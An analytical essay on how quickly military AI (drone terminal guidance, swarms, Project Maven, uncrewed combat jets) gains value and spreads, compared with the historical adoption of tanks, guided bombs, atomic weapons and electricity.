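# How fast military AI gains value and spreads after its first demonstrations

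## What has to happen between a demonstration and a changed military balance

Military artificial intelligence is software that does wartime tasks that used to require a person's eyes or judgement, such as finding targets in video or steering a drone. Governments and companies tend to demonstrate such systems early, often years before any army has many of them. How soon the technology changes what one state can do to another depends on the slower work of building the systems in quantity, training people to use them, and keeping them useful once an enemy starts to interfere.

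Small drones show the gap between a demonstration and a changed military balance. In October 2016 three American F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California. Each drone weighed 290 grams and had a 30-centimetre wingspan, according to The Engineer's *US deploys biggest ever micro-drone swarm*. The Department of Defense (2017) announced that the drones had made decisions collectively, adapted their formation in flight and "self-healed", meaning roughly that the group carries on when it loses members. Almost ten years later, and after four years of drone warfare, Ukraine was still testing swarms. blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026) quotes Danylo Tsvok, who directs a Ukrainian defence AI centre, as saying in May 2026 that they were "in the test phase".

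The autonomy that Ukrainian units do use in bulk is much more limited. The Ukrainian company Norda Dynamics supplies terminal guidance, software that steers a drone to a target its pilot has already chosen, even if the radio link drops during the approach. Swarmer (2026), a drone-software firm and Norda's business partner, says more than 60,000 Ukrainian drones are fitted with it. Swarmer gave that figure in a press release and did not report how many of the drones hit anything. Even so, the figure is nearly 600 times the size of the China Lake swarm.

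### Terms, and where to start the clock

A first demonstration is the first public or documented time a system does a military task, in a test or in combat. Fielding, which comes later, means delivering a working system to units with the training and supplies to use it. The fielding delay is the time between a technology working at the research frontier and its use across a force.

Adoption means changing a force's organisation, training and doctrine (its agreed way of fighting) so that it can use what it has fielded. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that this takes organisational capacity as well as money, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary. A force can begin this work before it has much to adopt. In July 2026 an American experimental unit held an exercise with the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet meant to accompany piloted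 fighters, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). The unit tried out procedures for refuelling the aircraft, loading missiles and launching it again, which a squadron would need before it could use the aircraft.

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first user to other states and armed groups. A countermeasure is a technology or tactic that makes a weapon less effective. The main countermeasure against drones is electronic warfare, which means jamming, deceiving or locating an enemy's radio, radar and satellite-navigation systems. Forces in turn develop ways around countermeasures. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, describes Ukrainian pilots who control drones through a fibre-optic cable, so there is no radio link to jam.

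The military balance is what rival states could achieve by force against each other. Because it is a comparison, it changes only when one side gains more than the other. If two armies acquire the same effective drone in the same month, a war between them may become deadlier without the balance changing.

The first demonstration is harder to identify than the definition suggests. Drone swarms were still in testing in May 2026, according to Tsvok, and the wait up to then ranges from eight months to more than twenty years, depending on which event counts as the first demonstration. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* treats Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which entered service more than twenty years ago, as a simple relative of the swarm because missiles fired in a salvo divide the targets among themselves. Counting from Perdix, the wait is about nine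 and a half years. It is about five if the count starts in Gaza in 2021, when Israeli forces used what the newspaper calls the first combat drone swarm. Swarmer's chief executive dates his company's use of swarm technology in combat to April 2024, according to blue News, but The Straits Times puts the firm's first reported success, with one operator controlling a scout drone and two bombers, in September 2025.

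Staged tests need particular care as starting points for measuring speed. Montgomery (2019) explains that outsiders find military strength hard to gauge, so states sometimes need demonstrations to convince others that they have a capability. A government that wants to impress a rival therefore has good reason to stage a demonstration as soon as the system can do the task once, in good weather and without enemy fire. Combat is a harder test, but a single success there may also be a trial that the army never repeats. A claim about speed means little unless it includes both the event from which time is measured and the event at which measurement ends.

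### Four factors that multiply

Military value is how much a system adds to what a force can achieve against an opponent who is trying to stop it. A rough way to think about it is as a product of four quantities:

military value ≈ N × E × A × S

N is the number of usable systems. E is the effect of each system when a trained crew uses it without interference. A is the share of the force able to use the systems, and S is the share of the effect that survives the enemy's countermeasures.

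Here is an example with invented round numbers. A force receives 1,000 attack drones a month and spreads them evenly among its units. A trained crew with a clear radio signal destroys one vehicle for every two drones, so E is 0.5. Four in ten units have trained crews, and jamming halves their results, so the force destroys 100 vehicles a month.

| Invented case | N: drones per month | E: vehicles per drone | A: share of force trained | S: share surviving countermeasures | Vehicles destroyed per month |
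|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.5 | 40% | 50% | 100 |
| Ten times the drones | 10,000 | 0.5 | 40% | 50% | 1,000 |
| Ten times the drones, new enemy jammer | 10,000 | 0.5 | 40% | 2% | 40 |
| Ten times the drones, almost nobody trained | 10,000 | 0.5 | 4% | 50% | 100 |

In the third case, the factories deliver every drone ordered, but the force is worse off than when it started. In the fourth, it has paid for ten times as many drones and gained nothing. With the new jammer in place, raising the surviving share from 2% to 4% adds 40 vehicles a month, as much as another 10,000 drones would, and a software change may well be cheaper than the drones.

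The American Replicator initiative, which the Biden administration launched in 2023, fell short on N. It promised autonomous systems in the "multiple thousands" within two years, but Steckler reports that by its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds of drones, most of them a model that costs about $100,000 apiece. Terminal guidance mainly raises S. Steckler cites a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from roughly 10–20% to around 70–80%. Taken at face value, that one change multiplied the share by between 3.5 and 8. But reaching the target is a generous measure of success, and Steckler adds that the strikes are still imprecise.

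E is the most troublesome factor because analysts have to decide what counts as an effect. American forces using AI targeting software struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. The effect is enormous if measured by the number of targets struck, but Steckler judges that the forces struggled to achieve favourable strategic or operational outcomes through the bombardment.

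The formula is also crude, because the four quantities affect one another. A very large number of drones can swamp a defence and raise S, at least for a while, but it also gives the enemy a stronger reason to invent a countermeasure, which lowers S later. Value also stops rising in proportion to N as a force runs short of targets worth hitting. Even so, a near-zero value for any one quantity still cancels large gains in the others.

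### Krepinevich's four elements

The American defence strategist Andrew Krepinevich reached a similar conclusion from history. Writing in 1994, in The National Interest's *Cavalry to Computer*, he defined a military revolution as what occurs when forces build new technologies into a significant number of military systems and combine them with new ways of fighting and new organisation, so that the conduct of war changes fundamentally. The gain in effectiveness, he wrote, is often tenfold or greater. He split the process into four elements:

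- technological change, the underlying advance, such as the combustion engine or radio;
- systems development, which turns the advance into usable equipment, such as a tank with a radio in it;
- operational innovation, a new idea of how to fight with that equipment;
- organisational adaptation, the new kinds of unit that can carry the idea out.

He held each element to be necessary and none to be sufficient, which is the logic of multiplying by zero.

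Krepinevich's best case is France in 1940. British and French armoured forces roughly matched the Germans in size and quality, and both sides had modern aircraft and radios. But the Germans had worked out how to combine tanks, aircraft and radio, and had formed panzer divisions to do it. France fell in six weeks. In the formula's terms, N and the technical part of E were about equal, and the difference lay in what each army could do with its machines. The battle of Cambrai in November 1917 shows the same thing at an earlier stage. Nearly 500 British tanks broke the German lines on a twelve-kilometre front within hours, but the British had made no plans to exploit such a fast breakthrough, and many of the tanks broke down. Krepinevich picked both cases to illustrate his argument, and luck and bad generalship played some part in 1940, so the cases make the argument plausible but don't measure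 how much organisation contributed.

His scheme differs from the formula in two ways. It has no separate element for quantity, only the requirement that the technology enter a "significant number" of systems. It also leaves out the enemy's response, although he warns that competitors soon "copy or offset" an early advantage. He was asking whether warfare had changed in kind, over transitions that took from about fifteen years to half a century. An estimate of how much a particular drone or program is worth this year has to include both quantity and countermeasures.

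He also set a high bar for calling something a revolution. He declined to call the 1991 Gulf War one, partly because American forces had not dramatically changed their doctrine or organisation, and he pointed out that they had dropped about as many laser-guided bombs on Southeast Asia in the 1972 Linebacker operations. A system can fall well short of that bar and still matter a great deal to the people it is used against.

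### The kinds of AI system, and what copying can and cannot do

AI doesn't fit neatly into frameworks made for weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, an enabling technology that goes into many machines. He writes that it can direct physical objects such as drones, process and interpret information, or help command operations. Four kinds of system cover most military uses now under discussion.

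Computer vision is software that recognises objects in pictures and video. The American military's Project Maven, in development since 2017, began by using it to pick out vehicles or buildings in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch.

Large language models are programs trained on huge amounts of text to understand and produce language. Militaries have so far used them mainly for staff work, such as summarising intelligence reports, drafting plans and preparing lists of targets. Maven has recently added frontier models (the most capable general models of their time), including Anthropic's Claude, as Steckler describes.

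Cyber agents are language models connected to software tools so they can pursue a goal on a computer network over many steps. An agent might search for a weakness, write code to exploit it, and then move on to the next machine. A defender can use the same abilities to find the weakness first and fix it.

Autonomy on drones and aircraft ranges from simple terminal guidance on FPV drones to the software that flies jets in the American Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, such as the YFQ-44A. An FPV drone is a small, cheap craft that a pilot steers through its own camera, usually into the target. In an October 2026 test, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad instructions in flight and its software worked out the manoeuvres, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The next month Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in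 formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported the first test flight of several together, in which they practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. In the war in Ukraine, the great majority of drones are still far from autonomous, and Steckler finds most FPV drones only as effective as the person flying them.

Once a program of any of the four kinds works, its owner can copy it at almost no cost, which was not true of tanks or battleships. Horowitz notes that training an advanced model takes a great deal of computing hardware, but running the finished product takes far less. His example is the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone that a distant pilot flies. A version that flew itself would look the same from outside but have different software. Copying also helps rivals, especially with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

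Hardware has to be made in factories, which themselves have to be built. *How fast could robot production scale up*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that building a new robot plant usually takes 10 to 12 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Copying software therefore raises N at once only where the machines to run it already exist. A headquarters full of computers can adopt a new language model quickly, subject to security checks and the staff's willingness to accept it. A drone needs an onboard processor, and The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, charges $300 for each of its guidance modules. According to Steckler, the best object-detection models that fit on small processors perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions, so the copy that reaches the front has a lower E than the one demonstrated in the lab.

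The US Air Force can update the software on its uncrewed jets faster than it can build up the fleet. In February 2026 it said that it had put outside companies' autonomy software into both of its prototype designs through a common government-owned standard, which lets it change the software without changing the aircraft, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026). The aircraft still follow an older timetable. The air force signed production contracts in June 2026 and plans to buy more than 150 jets by the end of the decade, out of an eventual 1,000 or so, as AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* reports. If programmers write much better piloting software in 2029, the air force could load it onto all of these jets as soon as testers clear it, but under present plans it would have about 150 of them.

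## How long earlier weapons took to matter

The tank, the guided bomb, the atomic bomb and military electrical equipment have all made the transition that AI systems are in now, from a first demonstration to a lasting place in war, and historians know most of the dates. The atomic bomb was used in combat three weeks after its first test, while guided bombs took nearly sixty years to make up most of the bombs American aircraft dropped in a war. Part of this difference comes from the technologies themselves, and part depends on which events people choose as the start and end.

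### The tank, 1916 to 1940

British officials watched a prototype tank cross trenches in Hatfield Park in early 1916, and the army soon ordered 100. On 15 September it sent the first of them into action at Flers, on the Somme. Only about 32 of the 49 tanks there reached their starting positions. Those that kept going helped the infantry take the village, but the front moved very little.

At Cambrai, fourteen months later, the British planned for the cavalry to pass through a gap in the German line and isolate the town, so Krepinevich is too harsh in writing that they had made no plans to exploit a fast breakthrough. The cavalry's attempt failed, and the British had too few infantry in reserve to follow up. They were also running out of tanks. Of their 378 fighting tanks (the others carried supplies and special equipment), they lost 179 on the first day, more of them to breakdowns and ditches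 than to German fire. A German counter-attack ten days later recovered most of the ground.

The attack at Amiens on 8 August 1918 went better. More than 400 fighting tanks attacked with infantry, aircraft and some 2,000 guns, and the Allies advanced up to 13 kilometres in a day. But the tanks wore out so quickly that only about 145 were fit to fight the next day, and only six on 12 August. Amiens opened the advance that ended the war three months later, but the Allies had to make most of that advance without tanks.

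The next big step took more than twenty years. *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a Historical Evaluation and Research Organization study of such delays directed by the military historian Trevor Dupuy for the US Army, dates the full assimilation of the tank to 1939–40. In its account, the British and French were willing to buy tanks during the First World War but not to change their tactics or organisation. The Germans reorganised their infantry into small teams that combined firepower with movement, but they missed the importance of the tank. They built only 20 of their own main design, the A7V, and first used it in March 1918. Between the wars, German planners combined tanks with these infantry tactics and added close air support.

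Germany won the first decisive victory with tanks after invading France in May 1940 with about 2,400 of them, more than half of them light models, against France's more than 3,000. Germany had also started later than Britain, which first used tanks in battle 18 months before Germany did, but by 1940 that head start no longer gave Britain an advantage.

### Guided bombs, 1943 to 2003

Both sides in the Second World War had guided bombs within about a year of the weapon's first use in combat. German aircraft began dropping radio-guided bombs in the summer of 1943. On 9 September two of them sank the Italian battleship *Roma* and killed more than 1,200 of its crew as it sailed to surrender to the Allies. The next year the Americans began using their own guided bomb, Azon, which the bombardier could steer left or right as it fell. American crews destroyed more than two dozen bridges in Burma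 with it.

Very little followed for two decades. The Americans dropped a few guided bombs in Korea, but air forces were planning for nuclear war, where a miss of several hundred metres mattered much less. Radio guidance was also awkward, because someone in the bomber had to keep the bomb in sight all the way down and an enemy could jam the signal.

The laser made guidance much easier. One crew points a laser at the target, and the bomb steers towards the reflected light. American engineers began testing the idea in 1965, and the US Air Force tried it in combat in 1968. Its best-known success came at the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam. The US had flown some 870 sorties against the bridge and lost 11 aircraft without bringing it down for good. On 13 May 1972, 14 Phantom fighters with laser-guided bombs knocked a span off its supports. Earlier attacks had probably weakened the bridge, so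 the comparison overstates the new bomb's advantage, but that advantage was still large.

In the 1991 Gulf War, guided bombs and other guided weapons still made up only about 17,000 of the 227,000 munitions that American aircraft used, or just under 8%. In Kosovo in 1999 the share was around 30 to 35%, depending on who counted and what they included. In Iraq in 2003 it was 68%, about 20,000 out of 29,000.

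The rise in the guided share is a little misleading, because the number of guided weapons grew by less than a fifth between 1991 and 2003, while the number of unguided ones fell from about 210,000 to about 9,000. By 2003 cheap satellite guidance, which works through cloud, had made it reasonable to expect a bomb to hit most targets, and air forces could plan campaigns around that expectation. A similar number of guided weapons was worth much more to a force that had learned to fight with few unguided ones.

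It is also unclear how much guided bombs contributed to the lopsided victory in the 1991 Gulf War. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* (2018), many American analysts took the result as proof of what precision weapons, stealth and new sensors could do. Dupuy credited air power, but also the superior quality of the American troops.

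### The atomic bomb and the rarity of sudden jumps

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Historians still argue about how much the atomic bombings and the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August each contributed to the surrender, but no other weapon in this section could be credited with a decisive result within a month of its first test.

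According to the US government's declassified count, the United States had 2 nuclear weapons at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 50 in 1948, 299 in 1950 and about 18,600 in 1960. The stockpile peaked at about 31,000 in 1967. It doubled roughly every 10 months between 1946 and 1950, and about every 20 months in the 1950s.

Yields grew even more abruptly. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. On 1 November 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen device with a yield of 10.4 million tons, nearly 700 times as much. The device and its cooling equipment weighed about 80 tons, and no aircraft could carry it. Hydrogen bombs that a bomber could deliver followed in 1954.

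The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test, using a design its spies had stolen from the Americans. Britain followed in October 1952, France in February 1960 and China in October 1964, more than 19 years after the American test. States that started with stolen plans or with scientists from the American project tested a bomb much sooner than those that had neither.

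AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched 37 technological trends to learn how often technologies make jumps like this one (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The group extended each trend forward as a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each new record represented. It found ten events that clearly put a measure more than 100 years ahead of its past trend, and five more that put one 10 to 100 years ahead. Another 48 events departed from a trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too patchy for Grace to count them as clear cases.

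Explosives show how the method works. Their power per kilogram, compared with TNT, rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The Nagasaki bomb came in at about 4,500:

doublings needed = log₂(4,500 ÷ 2) ≈ 11

years at the old rate ≈ 11 × 500 = 5,500

AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* puts the jump at about 7,000 years. The rough calculation gives a similar figure, and the difference does not matter here.

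Besides nuclear weapons, Grace's list includes the Paris Gun, a German cannon whose shells in 1918 went higher than anything people had sent up before, and the first intercontinental missile in 1958. It also includes a converted bomber that crossed the Atlantic nonstop in 1919, because the flight raised the speed at which a military load could make the trip. Nuclear explosives are the only entry where a leap in destructive power changed relations between states within months.

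A weapon can set a technical record without a matching gain in military value. The Paris Gun fired shells far higher than any earlier weapon, but it killed only about 250 people and did nothing to stop Germany losing the war. The distinction applies even to the atomic bomb. In March 1945, 279 American bombers killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night with incendiaries. The early atomic bombs let one aircraft do what had taken hundreds, but Grace puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and AI Impacts found no clear improvement in destruction per dollar.

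Some jumps in the data come from steady progress that crosses a threshold. Aircraft got faster and flew further every year after 1903, but they couldn't compete for the transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Autonomous drones could similarly improve for years without being useful, then become useful quite suddenly once they can finish a whole mission alone. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* finds no obvious equivalent in AI of the move from chemical to nuclear energy. That is a better reason to doubt a jump on the nuclear scale than any count of past trends.

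Grace writes that much of the data is unreliable and that deciding what counts as a clear jump took judgement, although she would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten clear jumps. AI Impacts also offered bounties for examples of jumps, so the 37 trends are not a fair sample of technology, and jumps are probably rarer in general than among those trends.

### Electricity, which arrived everywhere and slowly

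In *Engines of power* (2023), Ding and Dafoe use electricity to study how a general-purpose technology affects armed forces. They define this as a technology that keeps improving, finds uses in almost every sector, and reaches its full value only when people change other equipment to go with it. The steam engine and the computer are other examples. They argue that, unlike a single weapon, such a technology affects military power through many applications, strengthens the industry that makes everything else, and has its largest effects late.

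Writers in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries expected electric weapons. An 1889 publication described engines that would shock enemy soldiers, and a 1911 magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores from afar. Armies and navies instead got searchlights, telephones, radio, range-finding and better control of guns. Electric motors also made mass production easier in factories, which mattered a great deal in the Second World War.

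Radio and the electric firing of guns took decades to spread through armed forces. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had radio in 1900, the Russians and Japanese used it in their war of 1904–05, and by 1914 the Royal Navy had a patchy worldwide network. Aircraft got radios at the end of the First World War, but these worked very badly, and Germany didn't equip its air force with a complete set until 1938. Electric firing took longer. The Royal Navy introduced it in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only half of its battle fleet had director firing, in which one officer aims and fires a ship's main guns together. Electrification was also slow in American industry, where it didn't take off until the 1920s, four decades after the main inventions.

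To check that the delay was specific to electricity, not typical of the period, Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with the submarine, which armed forces adopted in the same years. They date the first modern submarine to 1900 and note that all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913, which they call a relatively short delay.

A single electrical application could spread about as fast as a single weapon, which weakens the argument that electricity took much longer to matter. The Royal Navy took 14 years to get from its first radio equipment to a rough worldwide network, and the submarine took 13 years to spread through the leading navies. Electricity looks much slower only if its delay is counted from the dynamo in 1866, or from Hertz, while the submarine's is counted from a finished boat. Navies had experimented with submarines long before 1900, and a Confederate one sank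 a Union warship in 1864. The evidence for a long delay is stronger for electricity as a whole, since new military uses kept appearing until radar in the 1940s.

Ding and Dafoe have better evidence on who benefits. They argue that general-purpose technologies favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry, whereas other scholars, including Horowitz, had suggested that commercial ones spread quickly and so narrow the gaps between forces. They test this with electricity in Britain and Russia. Russia's production of electricity per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported important components. The Russian military tried hard to make up for this by subsidising industry and training scientists, and it did well in a few areas, such as electric mines. But at Tannenberg in 1914, where the Germans took about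 100,000 prisoners, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could read its marching orders because the Russians lacked the means and skill to encrypt them.

Russia's submarines show that the country was not too poor or badly organised to adopt new technology. It began the First World War with 18 diesel-electric submarines, and in the Baltic its best class sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, compared with 15 for British submarines there over the war. It had also launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. However, the comparison does not fully separate Russia's submarine capability from its electrical weakness, because a main weakness of the submarines was their dependence on imported German engines, which Ding and Dafoe connect to Russia's weak electrical industry. They also acknowledge that electricity is a single case.

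### The intervals side by side

The table below gives the years from the starting event in the first column, and the type of event varies. The guided bomb row starts with combat because Germany tested the bombs in secret before 1943. The two electrical rows start when the Royal Navy first had the equipment, following Ding and Dafoe's dates.

| Technology and starting event | First combat use | Use in mass | Decisive result | A rival's equivalent |
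|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank (trials, early 1916) | 7 months | 2 years (Cambrai) | 2.5 years (Amiens) or 24 (France, 1940) | 2 years (Germany, 1918) |
| Guided bomb of any kind (combat, 1943) | Starting event | 29 years (Vietnam, 1972) | 29 years for bridges, 48 for a whole war | 1 year (United States, 1944) |
| Laser-guided bomb (tests, 1965) | 3 years | 7 years | 7 years for bridges, 26 for a whole war | About 10 years (Soviet Union) |
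| Atomic bomb (test, July 1945) | 3 weeks | Never | 1 month, disputed | 4 years (Soviet Union, 1949) |
| Naval radio (British fleet, 1900) | 4 years | 14 years | 14 to 18 years (First World War) | 4 years or less (Russia and Japan) |
| Electric firing of naval guns (early 1870s) | About 40 years | About 40 years | None clear | No firm date |

The "first combat use" column is the easiest to fill in but the least informative about a weapon's value. The "decisive result" column is the hardest to fill in. The tank took either 2.5 or 24 years to produce a decisive result, depending on whether Amiens counts as one, so someone arguing that weapons mature quickly or slowly can choose the figure that supports their case.

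The last column shows that rivals had their own tanks, early guided bombs and radio before the inventor of each got anything like a decisive result from it. The laser-guided bomb is a mixed case. It cut bridges before the Soviet Union had an equivalent, but did not shape a whole war until well afterwards. Only the atomic bomb gave its inventor a decisive result, if it was one, while no other state had one. The state that first demonstrated a weapon has usually had it a few years before its rivals, but they have usually acquired it before that state learned to get the most from it.

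Clark, Crone and Patt contrast precision strike with railways and telegraphs in *The Quick and the Dead*, a Hudson Institute report from March 2026. One country had precision strike first and kept an edge until others caught up. Every major power had railways and telegraphs by the late nineteenth century, but only Prussia built the organisation to move armies with them. The three expect the next change in warfare to follow the railway pattern, because cloud computing, AI and digital manufacturing are available worldwide. They have an interest in this conclusion, because they want the American military reformed along those lines. Still, the tank is a point in their favour, since every major army had tanks by 1940.

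### Dupuy's twenty years

Dupuy is the usual source for the claim that armies need about twenty years to absorb a new weapon. The Dupuy Institute quotes his 1980 book, *The Evolution of Weapons and Warfare*, as giving "approximately twenty years between introduction and assimilation". A 1964 study for the US Army had already stated this conclusion in almost the same words, so the book repeats the older finding and doesn't confirm it independently.

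The study separates three events: invention, when someone produces a workable prototype; adoption, when an army takes up a weapon based on it; and assimilation, when tactics, organisation and doctrine make full use of the weapon. The twenty years run from the first experimental adoption to assimilation. The process took longer where a country lacked imaginative military leaders, good coordination between its industry, science and armed forces, or a chance to learn from battle. Soldiers took about 50 years to work out how to fire the arquebus, an early handgun, in rotation so that the men reloading had some protection.

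The study calls it striking that the delay stayed about the same for a century while inventions came ever faster. If this is right, the pace of invention doesn't set the pace of change in armies, and a quicker supply of better AI models would not by itself shorten the delay.

The study also reports a delay of 15 to 20 years, but describes it inconsistently. The opening summary describes it as the time between invention and adoption. The conclusions describe it as the time between the end of a major war and the appearance of a new group of weapons, and attribute it to tight budgets, leftover stocks and wartime leaders who are content with what they know. The evidence in the body of the study fits the conclusions better, so this delay probably should not be added to the other twenty years to get a total of 35 or 40 from prototype to full use.

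How do they decide that an army has assimilated a weapon? The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization used four signs:

- troops use it confidently alongside other weapons;
- it works consistently in attack as well as defence;
- the force can cope with countermeasures, including ones it did not expect;
- the force's own casualties drop sharply.

The study acknowledges that it is easier to tell whether a weapon has been assimilated than to date the change, so its dates could drift towards round numbers. It was also done quickly, does not claim to give a definitive answer and largely leaves out Russian experience.

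The twenty-year estimate fits the cases above only roughly. The tank took about 23 years from Flers, but it was one of the cases behind the estimate, so it can't serve as a test. The laser-guided bomb took 23 years from its first use in combat to the Gulf War. Naval radio took about 14 years to reach something like general use. Guided bombs as a whole took 48 years, from the sinking of the *Roma* to 1991. Battlefield nuclear weapons don't fit any interval. The study reports that the US Army had no doctrine for them during the Berlin blockade of 1948 and years later was still struggling to produce one.

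Dupuy counted only six tactical systems in history, from Alexander's to the German blitzkrieg, that matched weapons and tactics well enough to win decisively with few losses. He thought strategic nuclear weapons were the only weapons that had changed the balance of power before any army built new tactics around them. The Dupuy Institute asks whether robotics and AI could produce a seventh system, but considers it more likely that opponents will adapt and fighting will continue to bring heavy losses without decisive results. A commenter on its article estimates that even the Germans kept their advantage from blitzkrieg for perhaps two years.

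### Missing cases and the effect of war

All of these histories are limited because people write about weapons that succeeded, such as the tank and the atomic bomb. Many other weapons worked in a trial but never came to matter, and few of them have a well-documented timeline. The histories can therefore show how long successful weapons took to matter, but not how likely a newly demonstrated weapon is to matter at all. Applying the twenty-year figure to a promising AI system assumes that the system will be one of the successes.

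The older records are also thin. Theodore Ropp, a historian who contributed to the 1964 study, writes in one of its annexes that most of the important details of how armies adopted new weapons are lost because nobody thought them worth recording. He says armies generally adopted them with "almost glacial slowness", which may be true, but the early evidence is poor.

War also makes these timelines hard to compare. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization notes that the Austro-Hungarian army turned down a workable tank design in 1911, and that the US Congress would never have voted billions for an atomic bomb in peacetime. The tank took seven months to get from Hatfield Park to Flers, and the atomic bomb took three weeks from its first test to Hiroshima, but in both cases the country was already fighting a desperate war. The long gap in the guided-bomb timeline falls mostly in years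 when no major power was fighting for its survival.

Ropp points out, however, that armies worked out many of their most complex systems in peacetime, including the armoured division, because they had time to think about the last war. War seems to hasten a weapon's first use and to test it, while some of the reorganisation happens afterwards. AI systems are now being tested in wars in Ukraine and Iran, and the armies in those wars could move faster than the peacetime record implies. Other armies have to learn from a distance, which Ropp's examples suggest is unreliable. Armies ignored some of the lessons of the American Civil War, and many of the lessons they took from colonial wars turned out to be wrong.

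### Whether AI belongs with electricity or with single weapons

Ding and Dafoe group AI with electricity. They date the current wave of AI to the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, add electricity's delay of about four decades, and conclude that the wait could last until around the 2050s. They expect the larger effects to come in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support. They argue that people who forecast a military transformation within ten or twenty years confuse rapid progress in a field with rapid adoption by armies.

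AI fits their definition well. It improves continually, and it already appears in drone guidance, targeting, staff work, cyber operations and piloting. It also depends on changes in other things, such as data links, onboard processors and the habits of headquarters staff. A new bomb mainly raises the effect of each strike, whereas AI can raise every factor in military value a little, including the number of systems if it makes factories more productive. Such small, widespread gains are slow to arrive and hard to see.

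So far, military AI has spread roughly as fast as electricity did, with a few important applications in combat and most of the armed forces' work not much changed. American forces in Iran used AI targeting software and Ukrainian units use terminal guidance, both on a large scale, but electricity also had early successes. Radio was first used in war 16 years after Hertz's demonstration of radio waves, and the bombing of Iran came about 14 years after deep learning's breakthroughs.

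The 2050s date is shaky because it adds one technology's delay to another's starting point. Ding and Dafoe mention evidence that each new general-purpose technology has taken less time than the last to raise productivity, which would bring the date forward. Electricity also needed power stations, cables and new motors before anyone could use it, while AI software often runs on existing computers and drones. On the other hand, Clark and colleagues warn that a military which adds AI without rebuilding how it develops and distributes changes will think faster but still be held up by budgets and approvals. Copying software does not shorten those delays.

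The comparisons with electricity and with single weapons partly overlap, because a weapon can depend on a general-purpose technology. Ding and Dafoe connect modern precision warfare to the transistor, which is one such technology. Guided bombs first succeeded in 1943, but further progress depended on lasers, compact electronics and satellite navigation. Once these existed, the bombs improved within a few years. An application can spread quickly once the technologies around it are ready, even though the general technology takes decades to spread through a force.

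How long military AI takes to matter will therefore depend on how it is used. Terminal guidance is a single application on a machine that factories already make in bulk, so the tank and the laser-guided bomb are better guides to it than electricity is. Both went from first combat to mass use in one to four years. For AI's effect on supply, maintenance, planning and intelligence across a whole force, the better comparison is with earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggest decades, with a wide margin in both directions. Dupuy's figure of twenty years falls between the two. Counted from 2017, when the American military began developing Project Maven, that period would end in 2037.

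## How software for targeting and cyber operations gains value in service

Project Maven is nine years into the twenty-year period implied by Dupuy's figure. The software reached a combat zone within its first year, but the operators there disconnected it. It took about five years to become clearly useful in a large war and nearly nine to support a major American air campaign. Most of its value came from changes the Pentagon and its contractors made after the first units had it.

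### Project Maven's first years

Maven started with a cheap demonstration. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, wanted AI to watch drone video, and a colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, was impressed and approved the project in April 2017, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book about Maven.

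By the end of that year Maven's algorithms were running on drone video in Somalia, where special operators found them useless. Manson says in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software labelled far too many things and examined each frame separately, so its labels flickered as it recognised an object in one frame and missed it in the next. The Maven team sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the display. They had to decide, for example, whether to mark a person with a box or with a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on their shoulder. The operators began using the software again, and during one live raid it detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Kraus reports, however, that more than half of the software's detections were wrong.

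Google, an early partner, decided not to renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018. Cukor turned to the data company Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System, a program that shows detections on a map and lets staff act on them. In 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which must be ready to deploy at short notice, began testing it for targeting. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the corps and the developers worked in 90-day cycles. The developers changed the software, soldiers tried it in an exercise, and the next changes were based on the results. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather shifted, they worked with the developers to improve it.

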